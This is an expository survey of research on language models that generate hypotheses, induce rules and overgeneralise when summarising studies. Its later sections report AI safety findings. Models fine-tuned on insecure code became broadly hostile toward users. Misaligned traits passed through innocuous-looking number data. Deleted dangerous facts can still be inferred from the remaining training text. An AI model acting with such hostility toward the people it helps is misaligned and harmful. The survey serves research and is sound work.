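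Zhong and colleagues ran the system on 675 pairs of collections, containing 4.4 million texts, and it reported 3,296 differences. Human checking was expensive, so they paid raters about $1,500 to check only 21 of these. Thirteen passed a statistical test designed to let through no more than one false discovery in ten, on average. The other 3,275 would probably have passed less often, because the researchers had picked the 21 partly for their good chance of passing. The smaller model's estimate of V was higher than the human one for all five discoveries that the paper describes in detail, and for legroom its estimate was 0.38.

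A valid difference between two collections can still be useless. If one collection contains the essays with the highest marks, "achieves higher scores" separates the two but explains nothing. The system is given a goal to exclude such answers. To measure the goal's effect, Zhong and colleagues made 300 artificial pairs of collections with one relevant difference, such as topic, and one irrelevant but more obvious difference, such as language. With GPT-4 proposing the hypotheses, the full system found the relevant difference 27% of the time, compared with 15% without the goal and 8% with the goal but without the step that checks hypotheses against the texts.

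### A bank of hypotheses

D5 proposes its hypotheses once and filters them. HypoGeniC, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) present in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, goes on to write new ones for the cases that the old ones get wrong. On hotel reviews it works like this:

1. A model reads a few labelled reviews and writes some hypotheses, which form the bank.
2. For the next labelled review, the model makes several predictions, each based on one of the highest-scoring hypotheses in the bank.
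3. The system updates the scores of those hypotheses.
4. If too many of them were wrong, the review joins a pool of hard cases.
5. When the pool holds ten reviews, the model reads them and writes new hypotheses. The bank keeps the best of the old and new ones, and the pool starts again from empty.

The score comes from research on a gambler's problem, which is how to divide one's plays between slot machines that have paid well and machines that one has hardly tried. For a hypothesis that the system has tested on *n* reviews, after *t* reviews in all, it is:

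score = (share of the *n* predictions that were right) + α√(log *t* / *n*)

The second term is a bonus for hypotheses with few tests, and α sets its size. One rule HypoGeniC found is that reviews mentioning a special occasion, such as a wedding, are more likely to be genuine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this rule is new and has been right on 3 reviews out of 5, while an older rule about emotional language has been right on 28 out of 40. If α is 0.5 and *t* is 100, the wedding rule scores 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 and the older rule scores 0.70 + 0.17 = 0.87. The wedding rule therefore gets more tests despite its lower accuracy. If it is still right only 60% of the time after 40 tests, its score drops to about 0.78 and it falls behind the older rule.

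Zhou and colleagues used 200 labelled reviews of Chicago hotels and tested the rules on 300 others. People do no better than chance on this task.

| Percentage of reviews classified correctly | Claude 2.1 | Mixtral | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples in the prompt, no rules | 51.0 | 56.3 | 55.0 |
| First hypotheses only, no updates | 70.3 | 60.3 | 56.0 |
| HypoGeniC | 75.3 | 68.0 | 60.7 |

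These are the best results over many settings, which makes the method look better than it is. Two conventional classifiers trained on the same 200 reviews scored 84.0% and 88.7%, though neither produces readable rules. On reviews from other websites and four cities, the classifiers' accuracy fell by 10 or 11 percentage points, while that of HypoGeniC's rules rose slightly. This suggests the rules describe something about fake reviews in general. The better classifier was still more accurate on these reviews, at 78.7% against 74.7% for Claude 2.1 using the rules.

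As with execution accuracy, a rule's score also depends on the model that applies it. GPT-3.5 classified 57.3% of the reviews correctly when it applied the best single rule it had written. Claude 2.1 classified 75.3% correctly with the best single rule from GPT-3.5's set.

### Recovering planted rules

Nobody has a complete list of the true rules about fake reviews, so accuracy on real reviews cannot show how many of them a system has missed. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore also includes datasets built around rules the researchers chose themselves. One rule might be, for example, that a college admits students with an A in maths. The researchers would create applicants and outcomes that follow this rule, then turn the applicants into written descriptions. The system sees only the descriptions and outcomes.

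A system's discovery rate is the share of the relevant features that it finds, multiplied by the average rating, from 0 to 1, that a model judge gives its descriptions of their effects. If four features matter and the system finds three, with ratings of 1, 1 and 0.5, the rate is 3/4 × 2.5/3 = 62.5%. False rules don't lower the rate, so a system can raise it by guessing freely. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) points out that a proposal may be valid without matching any planted hypothesis, so a system can also lose credit unfairly.

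In the easiest datasets, where one feature decided the outcome and nothing distracted from it, HypoGeniC recovered 93.8% with its best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Random errors in the outcomes reduced this to 40.0%, and irrelevant features to 38.3%. Rules that combined two features were no harder than simple ones, and Llama's rate rose from 87.5% to 100%. But when rules combined three or four features, the best model recovered only 38.8%. Stronger models from 2026 would probably do better, since the four that Liu and colleagues tested were small or are now old.

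Models achieved some of their success on easy datasets without induction. Given only a description of the task and no data, they still recovered more than half of the planted rules about college admission and shoe sales, presumably because some rules, such as good marks helping admission, are easy to guess. Liu and colleagues therefore reversed the admission rules so that the college preferred students with an F in maths. Three of the four models still found the reversed rules when these were simple. The average discovery rate was below 15% when the rules were both complicated and surprising, which is when such a system would be most useful.

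### When rules disagree

A system with ten rules needs a way to settle conflicts between them. For example, a review might mention a wedding, which suggests a real guest, but also use many superlatives, which suggests a fake. *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) settles such conflicts with logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

In RLIE, a language model writes the rules and applies each one to each text separately. A rule's vote, *z*, is +1 if it suggests that the review is fake, −1 if it suggests that the review is genuine, and 0 if it does not apply. The regression then finds the weights, *w*, that best predict the labels:

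P(fake) = σ(b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …)

Here *b* is a constant, and the function σ turns any number into a probability. The model then receives the 20 texts with the worst predictions and revises its rules or adds new ones. This cycle repeats.

The regression sets all the weights together, so two rules that make nearly the same point do not count twice. However, a weight of zero does not show that a rule is false. When predicting which of two headlines gets more clicks, RLIE gave a weight of zero to the rule that urgency attracts readers. Yang and colleagues conclude that the rule is ineffective, but it might instead be true and add nothing to the rules RLIE kept about surprise and relatable content.

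They then tested whether language models could replace the regression when given the rules and weights in their prompts. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, including fake reviews, headlines and retweets.

| Who makes the final prediction | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3 235B | Qwen3-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.5 | 71.4 | 69.7 |
| Model with the rules | 70.8 | 69.2 | 67.1 |
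| Model with the rules and weights | 68.6 | 68.8 | 65.5 |
| Model with the rules, weights and the regression's answer | 71.7 | 69.1 | 68.5 |

All three models did worse on average with the weights than without them. In the last row, a model could have matched the regression by copying the answer in its prompt, but the models gave a different answer often enough to lower their scores.

The form of the weights may be part of the problem. In the headline task, the rule about surprise had a weight of 0.039 and the rule about relatable content had 0.005. If the constant is zero, a vote from the surprise rule moves the probability from 50% to about 51%. That is enough for the regression, which picks whichever headline is above 50%, but a reader could reasonably take 0.039 to mean that the rule hardly matters. None of the four conditions gave plainer advice, such as "follow the surprise rule first",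 so the experiment does not show that models cannot rank rules by importance.

### Rules that predict for the wrong reason

A rule can do well on held-out texts and still be misleading. Zhong and colleagues found that women's descriptions of happy moments mention children or family more often than men's do. They warn that this does not show that family matters more to women's happiness, because women might mention people of all kinds more often.

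*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case from speeches in the US Congress. An earlier method had found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicts a Republican speaker. The prediction was accurate, but members of whichever party holds the majority use the phrase most, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the phrase predicted a Democratic speaker instead. Held-out speeches from the same collection could not reveal the mistake because they had the same imbalance.

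Their system, ExperiGen, looks for such problems before accepting a rule. One model proposes a hypothesis, and a second designs and runs a statistical test. The first model then uses the result to refine the hypothesis or to suggest another explanation for the next test to try to rule out. For the congressional phrase, it suggested the session as the explanation, and once the test controlled for session, the phrase predicted nothing. Data scientists who reviewed the accepted hypotheses rejected fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's, compared with 20% to 25% of those from earlier methods.

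The software can only control for a factor that a model proposes and that the data record. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) instead has the researcher name the factors in advance. This helps when the researcher knows the subject well, but would still miss any factor the researcher does not suspect.

### Rules from court judgments

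Judges who decide similar cases may follow a rule that none of their judgments spells out. *Legal Rule Induction* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find such rules. The researchers collected over nine million Chinese civil and criminal judgments and grouped those that cited the same articles of law. They then removed the citations and gave models sets of five to ten judgments. The models had to write rules that each contained a condition, a legal consequence, and an action that the law permits, forbids or requires. Each rule had to apply to more than half of the judgments in the set.

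The reference rules are either *explicit*, meaning they are in the statutes, or *implicit*, meaning they appear only in how courts decide cases. Legal researchers wrote both kinds for 216 test sets, and a model judge compared the models' rules with the researchers'.

| Model and method | Explicit rules found | Implicit rules found | Share of its own rules that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, direct | 74.7% | 43.0% | 70.9% |
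| GPT-4o, direct | 55.6% | 27.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 41.6% | 14.5% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 66.1% | 47.7% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with a loop | 84.8% | 64.8% | 57.0% |
| Ministral-8B, direct | 48.7% | 21.4% | 44.8% |
| Ministral-8B, fine-tuned | 83.3% | 58.0% | 72.5% |

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o found fewer rules, but a larger share of them were correct. The loop checks each rule against the judgments, then looks for whatever the accepted rules do not cover. With it, DeepSeek-V3 found more rules, but a smaller share were correct. Fine-tuning helped most, giving the small model Ministral-8B the best overall balance. However, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training rules and DeepSeek-V3 graded the results, so part of the gain may come from learning to write rules in a style that the grader recognises.

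The explicit rules are weak evidence of induction, because a model may already know the statutes. The implicit ones are a better test, but some of them are not rules of law in the usual sense. Fan and colleagues' example is that Chinese courts often sentence men more harshly than women for comparable offences, a practice that no statute requires. A lawyer could use this pattern to predict a sentence, but a system that offered it to a judge as a rule to follow would be recommending discrimination.

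Five to ten judgments are also too few to establish a pattern like that, which depends on comparing men and women whose offences were similar. Each set contains only judgments that cite the same articles, so it will usually leave out cases in which a judge could have applied an article but chose not to. Most exceptions are therefore missing, as they are in DEER.

### From "more general" to "new"

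The rules so far don't have to be new to their readers, but scientists want hypotheses that nobody has published. People have searched existing texts for such hypotheses since 1986, when, according to *Dyport* (2023), Don Swanson introduced the idea of "undiscovered public knowledge". For example, some papers may report that A affects B and others that B affects C, without anyone having asked whether A affects C.

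In *Large Language Models for Automated Open-domain Scientific Hypotheses Discovery*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2023) adapted the approach of DEER, by the same first author, to proposing scientific hypotheses. Their system, MOOSE, reads news reports, encyclopedia articles and other web pages. It picks a background, then looks for a second text that might suggest something new about it. In one example from their dataset, the background is the spread of payment by facial recognition, and the second text describes the herding effect, people's tendency to copy one another. Together they suggest that customers are more likely to pay this way if the customers ahead of them do. Language models then check each hypothesis and give feedback, so MOOSE can repair a weak hypothesis that CoLM would have discarded.

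MOOSE checks hypotheses against a revised version of DEER's four criteria. It still checks whether a hypothesis is true of the world, but no longer checks separately whether the hypothesis fits the facts. It replaces "not trivial" with "clear and detailed", and "more general than the facts" with "new".

Judging whether a rule is new takes more information than judging whether it is more general than some facts. Anyone who has the rule and the facts can check that it is more general, but whether it is new depends on everything published up to that day. The rule about carnivorous plants is general but was already known. The claim that one particular sundew has eleven leaves may be new, but it describes only one plant. The evidence is also related to the rule differently. The three plants with traps are instances of the DEER rule, whereas an article on herding and a news report about payments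 contain no instance of a customer copying the person in front, so they suggest the hypothesis but do little to support it.

A hypothesis that is claimed to be new is also harder to prove, because someone must first show that no earlier publication contains it. Zhou and colleagues searched Google Scholar for HypoGeniC's rules and found earlier support for several, such as the rule that fake reviews are more emotional, but none for the rule about weddings. Such a search can miss a paper that makes the same point in other words.

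Checking whether a new hypothesis is true is harder still. DEER's judge could compare a rule with common knowledge, but if a judge accepts a scientific hypothesis because it matches what is already known, that is a reason to doubt that it is new. HypoBench's ratings show this trade-off between plausibility and novelty. When GPT-4o-mini wrote hypotheses from the literature alone, a model judge gave them 4.14 out of 5 for plausibility and 2.11 for novelty. With iterative refinement on data, plausibility fell to 3.83 and novelty rose to 2.97.

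New claims are also more likely to be false, so passing the same test is weaker evidence that they are true. Suppose a test passes 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If half of the claims tested are true, 94% of those that pass will be true. If only one in twenty is true, 46% of those that pass will be true.

MOOSE's results don't meet this burden, because a hypothesis counted as valid if it seemed true to someone who read it, and nobody tested the hypotheses by observing customers. GPT-4 rated MOOSE's hypotheses 3.39 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.48 for a simpler method, and gave both about 3.9 for validity. Three doctoral students in social science also rated 400 hypotheses, and Yang and colleagues report that the students found many both novel and valid.

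### Testing hypotheses that are new

Hypotheses that are new to the model but already tested by scientists can provide firmer evidence. *Large Language Models are Zero Shot Hypothesis Proposers* (2023) reports that models produced hypotheses that were absent from their training data but confirmed by later papers. *Large Language Models as Biomedical Hypothesis Generators* divides its data by publication date for the same reason, and *MOOSE-Chem* (2024) tests rediscovery in chemistry. Such tests can show that a model could have had a good idea before scientists did, but they give no credit for a correct idea that nobody has published yet.

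*ResearchBench*, by Liu, Yang and colleagues, divides the work of developing hypotheses into finding an inspiration, combining it with the background, and ranking the resulting hypotheses. When GPT-4o picked the most promising 4% of candidate papers, the right inspiration was among them 45.7% of the time, even though this might seem the hardest step because nobody is supposed to know yet that the paper is relevant.

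The survey *LLM4SR* (2025) calls experiments the most reliable test of a hypothesis that is new to everyone. Systems in which models debate and review one another's hypotheses, such as the one in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), can remove some bad candidates beforehand, but the reviewing models can draw only on the existing literature or their training.

Sengupta and colleagues did more than most researchers to check whether their hypotheses were novel. They first asked five professors to rate 25 of ExperiGen's hypotheses about what makes online arguments persuasive. The professors considered 88% of them novel and 76% worth pursuing. The researchers then searched the literature for hypotheses from all their datasets and found that only about 40% were undocumented. The 88% and 40% figures cover different sets of hypotheses, but the gap suggests that experts may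 overestimate novelty when they rely on memory.

They then worked with a large consumer brand to test a hypothesis that ExperiGen had generated from web pages, that sign-up forms do better if they are centred and have a soft shadow. The company sent half its visitors to the existing page and half to a redesigned one. The new page brought in 15,100 sign-ups and the old one 3,400, an increase of 344%. Because the company assigned visitors at random, the redesign almost certainly caused the increase. The experiment does not show whether the centring or the shadow was responsible, or whether the rule holds for other companies. It also tested only one hypothesis out of many.

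*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (November 2026) could test many more hypotheses because it used benchmark results that other researchers had already measured. In one part, a model saw the results of 100 experiments, each measuring how a change to one component of a small neural network affected its accuracy. The model proposed ten rules about when a given change helps more. A panel of language models estimated how likely such rules were to be true, and the researchers checked the rules against the measurements. Selecting among the hypotheses raised the share of true ones by more than the panel had expected.

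This design addresses both parts of the burden of proof. The measurements settle whether a rule is true, and the panel's estimates roughly measure how surprising it is, at least to language models. But the design requires a table of answers prepared in advance, and most questions about customers, courts or plants don't have one.

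## Generalisations that models make unasked, 2024 to 2026

In the experiments described so far, somebody asked a model for a rule, but models also generalise unasked. During training, a model can pick up a pattern that runs through thousands of separate documents and later put it into words, which requires an ability to induce. When a model summarises a medical trial, it can turn a finding about a few hundred patients into a claim about everyone with the disease. This is a failure to keep to extraction and requires no ability to induce, because dropping a few words is enough to broaden a sentence.

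### Patterns that no document states

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on short documents that each gave one small fact about something hidden. One document might put "City 50337" 16,900 km from Sydney. No document says that City 50337 is Paris, and the number is random, so the model cannot have read the answer elsewhere. After training, the researchers asked which city it was, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning allowed. They call this ability *inductive out-of-context reasoning*, because the evidence is in the training data and not in the prompt (the context). They tried five tasks:

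| Task | One training document | What is hidden | How well GPT-3.5 stated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The distance or direction between a coded city and a known one | The city | Right 56% of the time |
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | The coin's chance of landing heads | Better than chance on which side it favours, poor on the exact figure |
| Functions | The output of a coded function for one input | The function, such as *x* + 14 | Right for most of the simple functions |
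| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs, all from one of two unnamed functions | Both functions, such as *x* − 1 and 3*x* | Poor, but better than chance |
| Parity learning | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value, where guessing gives 50% |

In the first task, each of five hidden famous cities had about 5,000 documents giving its distance from known cities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby town would reveal the answer, and the distances contained random errors of up to 200 km. The models could also use what they had inferred. Although no training document mentioned food, they put 57% probability on the right answer when they had to pick a common food of the hidden city from five dishes, four of them from neighbouring countries.

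Only some of this is induction in the strict sense. The function *x* + 14 is a general rule, since it covers numbers far outside the range used in training. But distances to a few known cities determine a point on the globe, and enough odd-or-even sums determine every hidden value, so those two tasks are closer to deduction from scattered premises. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) counts all such cases as induction because it defines induction more broadly, as inferring a common pattern from observations in the training data.

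A model might answer "Paris" because Paris is a popular answer. Treutlein and colleagues therefore measured how often a model gave each correct answer to questions where that answer was wrong. For example, they compared how often a model gave *x* + 14 as the definition of the correct function with how often it gave *x* + 14 for other functions. For multiple-choice questions about cities, they compared the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models beat these baselines on all five tasks.

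The researchers also put up to 200 of the relevant documents into GPT-3.5's prompt. It did worse on every task than after fine-tuning, and essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. The fine-tuned model is therefore unlikely to have recalled distances from training and worked out the city while answering, since GPT-3.5 could not do that even with the distances in its prompt. The comparison is not an even test of the two ways of learning, though, because fine-tuning used thousands of documents for each hidden city and the prompted model had to answer at once. A model that could write out its reasoning might have treated the distances as a geometry problem.

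### Where it fails

Success depended heavily on the model's existing biases. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when its training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French town. Treutlein and colleagues therefore used only large, famous cities, so the 56% comes from cases in which the model's bias helped.

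The results for functions are harder to explain. Models gave the right definition of *x* − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of finding *x* + 5, giving close but wrong answers such as *x* + 2 and *x* + 3. The familiarity of a function cannot fully explain this difference, because models did well on *x* + 883 in another run.

In the coin experiment, the models had learned more than they could state. Half were trained on coins that landed on one side 70% of the time, and half on coins that did so 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. When the researchers asked which figure was right, every model preferred 80%, but the models trained on 80% preferred it more strongly. The researchers could use this difference to sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly.

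Perhaps the training only attaches a new name to something the model already knows. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model. Fine-tuning often did little more than add one fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state. When they trained only such a vector, it worked at least as well. In a related task, where the model learned to make safe choices, the words closest to the vector included "lowering" and "cautious".

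This would fit the mistake about Istanbul if training finds a vector for a famous city more easily than for a less famous one. But the vectors for cities and functions had no readable meaning, and training from different random starts produced quite different vectors. The ability also almost disappeared on both tasks when Wang and colleagues let training adjust every layer of the model instead of one.

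### Deleting a fact but not its traces

Treutlein and colleagues began with a safety problem. A developer who wants to keep a dangerous fact out of a model can delete every document that states it, but the remaining documents may still imply it, as the distances imply Paris. The developer would also have trouble noticing that the model had inferred the fact, because searching the training data would not reveal it and the model could use it without ever writing it down.

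In 2024 the researchers thought that models were unlikely to do this where it mattered, because a real case would need much more complex reasoning. Nearly everything in their own training sets was relevant to the hidden facts, whereas ordinary training data mixes such hints with a lot of irrelevant text. A dangerous fact is also likely to be obscure, which would make it more like Ankara than Paris. These reasons are less reassuring now, because GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, and the models of 2026 are far more capable than either.

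In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), models trained on filtered data improved more slowly on the removed subject as training compute grew. But a filter that removes a whole subject also removes most of the hints. The problem Treutlein and colleagues describe arises when a developer deletes one fact and keeps the rest of the subject, for instance because biology students need it.

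*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models could sometimes complete a text word for word after researchers had removed it from the training data. A filter that looks for whole passages can miss partial copies.

A person could use the distances to City 50337 as evidence, but sometimes a human reader could not recognise the hint at all. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on number sequences generated by a misaligned model, meaning one that behaves harmfully in ways its developers did not intend. This training could make the new models misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

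### Broad changes from narrow training

A model can also generalise from its training to its own behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. GPT-4o then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of ordinary questions about 20% of the time, though it had given none before. GPT-4.1, a newer model, did so about 50% of the time. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

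The training examples fit at least two rules, a narrow one (write flawed code) and a broad one (harm the person who asks for help). The narrow rule already covers every example, so the data don't require the broad one. In a control experiment, the code was the same but the user had asked for flaws, for instance to teach a security class, and the broad change did not appear. Flawed code is no sign of malice when the user wants it, so those examples gave much less support to the broad rule. Betley and colleagues likewise suggest that models generalise from the intent that the examples seem to show.

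In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that the effect varies from one test question to another, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helps predict how it will answer afterwards. What a model generalises therefore depends partly on what it was like before the training, as it did with the cities.

Models do not always generalise by a rule that a person would recognise. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of an open model to favour sports teams from coastal US states and another to favour teams from the South, with about 100 examples each. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative. Both copies changed their political answers, but in similar ways and with no clear leaning. They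 may have learned to express opinions, which the original model avoided, or they may have become less coherent. Some replies were gibberish when Terry asked for explanations.

### Models' accounts of their own behaviour

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for the features of each option. The models could later report these learned weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices.

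Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested models that had become misaligned. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on flawed code, then retrained them on correct versions. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' answers were and asked the models to rate themselves. The scores run from 0 (harmless) to 1:

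| Training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then right trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Flawed code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Over all 15 models, including the originals, the correlation between the two measures was 0.79. But asking a model about itself may not be a reliable safety check. In the second row, the models retrained on trivia rated themselves nearly harmless, although their worst answers were still often harmful. The measured score counts only the worst of ten replies, so the two columns are not on quite the same scale. It is also unclear how much self-knowledge the high ratings show, since a model that has become inclined to give hostile answers might call itself evil because of that inclination.

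Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, got a much weaker result when they asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as whether they would lie under pressure. The predictions barely correlated with what the models did (0.04). Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well (0.28). The models seem to have drawn on general knowledge of how AI systems behave.

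Both findings can be right. Narrow training makes one large change, and a model may be able to report that change even if it cannot report the smaller ways it differs from other models.

### Summaries broader than their sources

In a summary, a claim broader than the source is a mistake even if it happens to be true.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested how often models make this mistake. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, most of them summaries of 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals. Two coders then looked for three signs of a broad conclusion:

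- It makes an unquantified claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective". Linguists call this a generic.
- It puts the result in the present tense, where a past tense would limit it to the people studied.
- It recommends an action.

In one trial, weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the dose, the placebo and the 26-week period.

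Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% already had a broad conclusion. The table gives the percentage of summaries with a broad conclusion, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. Peters and Chin-Yee did not try the instruction on every model.

| Model | Plain request | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
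| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made every model except Claude 3.5 overgeneralise more. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to trying not to think of a pink elephant and then being unable to think of anything else, but they did not test the idea. Newer models also tended to overgeneralise more than older ones, except for ChatGPT-4.5. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this may be because the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones.

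The comparison with people used 100 full medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were about as cautious as the articles. The models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad conclusions, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when the outcome is common. If 30% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as many. The experts were also writing for other experts, and summaries by a university press office might have been less cautious.

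The results depend heavily on verb tense. For the four older models, under every instruction, the number of abstracts whose summaries overgeneralised equals the number whose summaries changed the past tense to the present. One summary changed the finding that coffee "did not result in" extra heartbeats to the claim that it "does not" increase them. Many readers would hardly notice the difference. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers could make their systems summarise results in the past tense, which would improve the scores. But a past-tense summary such as "dulaglutide was effective and safe" would still omit the dose, the comparison with placebo and the 26-week period.

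### Newer models

Later studies have tested newer models for related mistakes. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined changes in how certain a claim sounds, as when a scan that *may* show lung disease becomes one that does. Five models rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and a model judge compared the certainty of the two versions. Human raters agreed only weakly with one another about certainty, but the judge's ratings were closer to their average than a typical rater's were.

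| Percentage of sentences with changed certainty | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

When the models changed how certain a claim sounded, most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make it sound more certain as to make it sound less certain. Claude's advantage in the earlier study did not carry over to news, where it and Gemini wrote in the style of science journalism and replaced cautious verbs with ones like "discovered".

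The two studies reached different conclusions about lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting it to 0, because the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower there than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable next word, which is equivalent to temperature 0, consistently made the distortion of certainty worse. The studies examined different models and different mistakes, so both results may be correct, but a low temperature is not a dependable fix. Prompting models to preserve certainty helped but did not solve the problem.

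Models may generalise unasked partly because they treat generics as stronger claims than scientists do. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions to 432 people and to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Laypeople rated the generic versions as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. The researchers had expected laypeople to give the highest ratings. The study measured how models rate generics, so it does not show why they write them. It does suggest that scientists and laypeople will interpret the same summary differently.

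People add material to summaries too, but *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that they more often do so deliberately, to give context, while models more often make it up. When models rework their own output, the changes accumulate. Belem and colleagues had Claude 4.5 paraphrase medical sentences repeatedly, and 20% of the sentences sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five.

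## Finding a hidden rule by asking for evidence, 2024 to 2026

In most of the experiments so far, someone else chose the evidence and the model only had to find a rule that fitted it. Scientists also have to choose what evidence to gather next, and a poor choice can keep them from discovering that a rule is wrong, however carefully they reason about the results. Since 2024, several groups have tested how well language models make this choice, mostly with versions of a number game from 1960.

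### Wason's number game

The game comes from *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), by the psychologist Peter Wason. He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted the rule. When they felt sure of the rule, they announced it, and if they were wrong they could carry on.

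The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. People tended to think of something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two, and to try sets like 8, 10, 12. The answer was always yes, so they grew confident and announced the wrong rule. Only six people were right the first time, though 21 eventually found the rule. Those six had tried, on average, 1.79 sets that went against their current idea for every set that agreed with it. For people whose first announcement was wrong, the figure was 0.24.

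Psychologists came to treat this as a standard example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

### When a test can refute a hypothesis

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of this behaviour is better described as a preference for positive tests. A positive test is a case that the current hypothesis says will fit the hidden rule, and a negative test is a case that it says will not. Either kind can refute a hypothesis, depending on how the cases it covers compare with those the true rule covers:

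| The hypothesis | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is too narrow | No | Yes, if the answer is "yes" |
| Is too broad | Yes, if the answer is "no" | No |
| Partly overlaps the rule | Yes, if the answer is "no" | Yes, if the answer is "yes" |
| Has no cases in common with the rule | Yes, always | Yes, if the answer is "yes" |
| Is the same as the rule | No | No |

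Wason's game belongs in the first row, because the true rule is "increasing numbers" and every set of even numbers going up by two also fits it. A player with the narrower hypothesis can try 8, 10, 12 and then 100, 102, 104 and keep getting "yes". For the negative test 1, 2, 3, the hypothesis predicts "no" but the answer is "yes", so the player has to look for a broader rule. A negative test such as 6, 4, 2 is less useful, because both the hypothesis and the true rule predict "no".

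The advice reverses if the two rules are swapped. Suppose the hidden rule is "even numbers going up by two" and the player thinks it is "increasing numbers". Then 1, 2, 3 is a positive test, and the answer "no" refutes the player's hypothesis. Negative tests such as 6, 4, 2 can never refute it.

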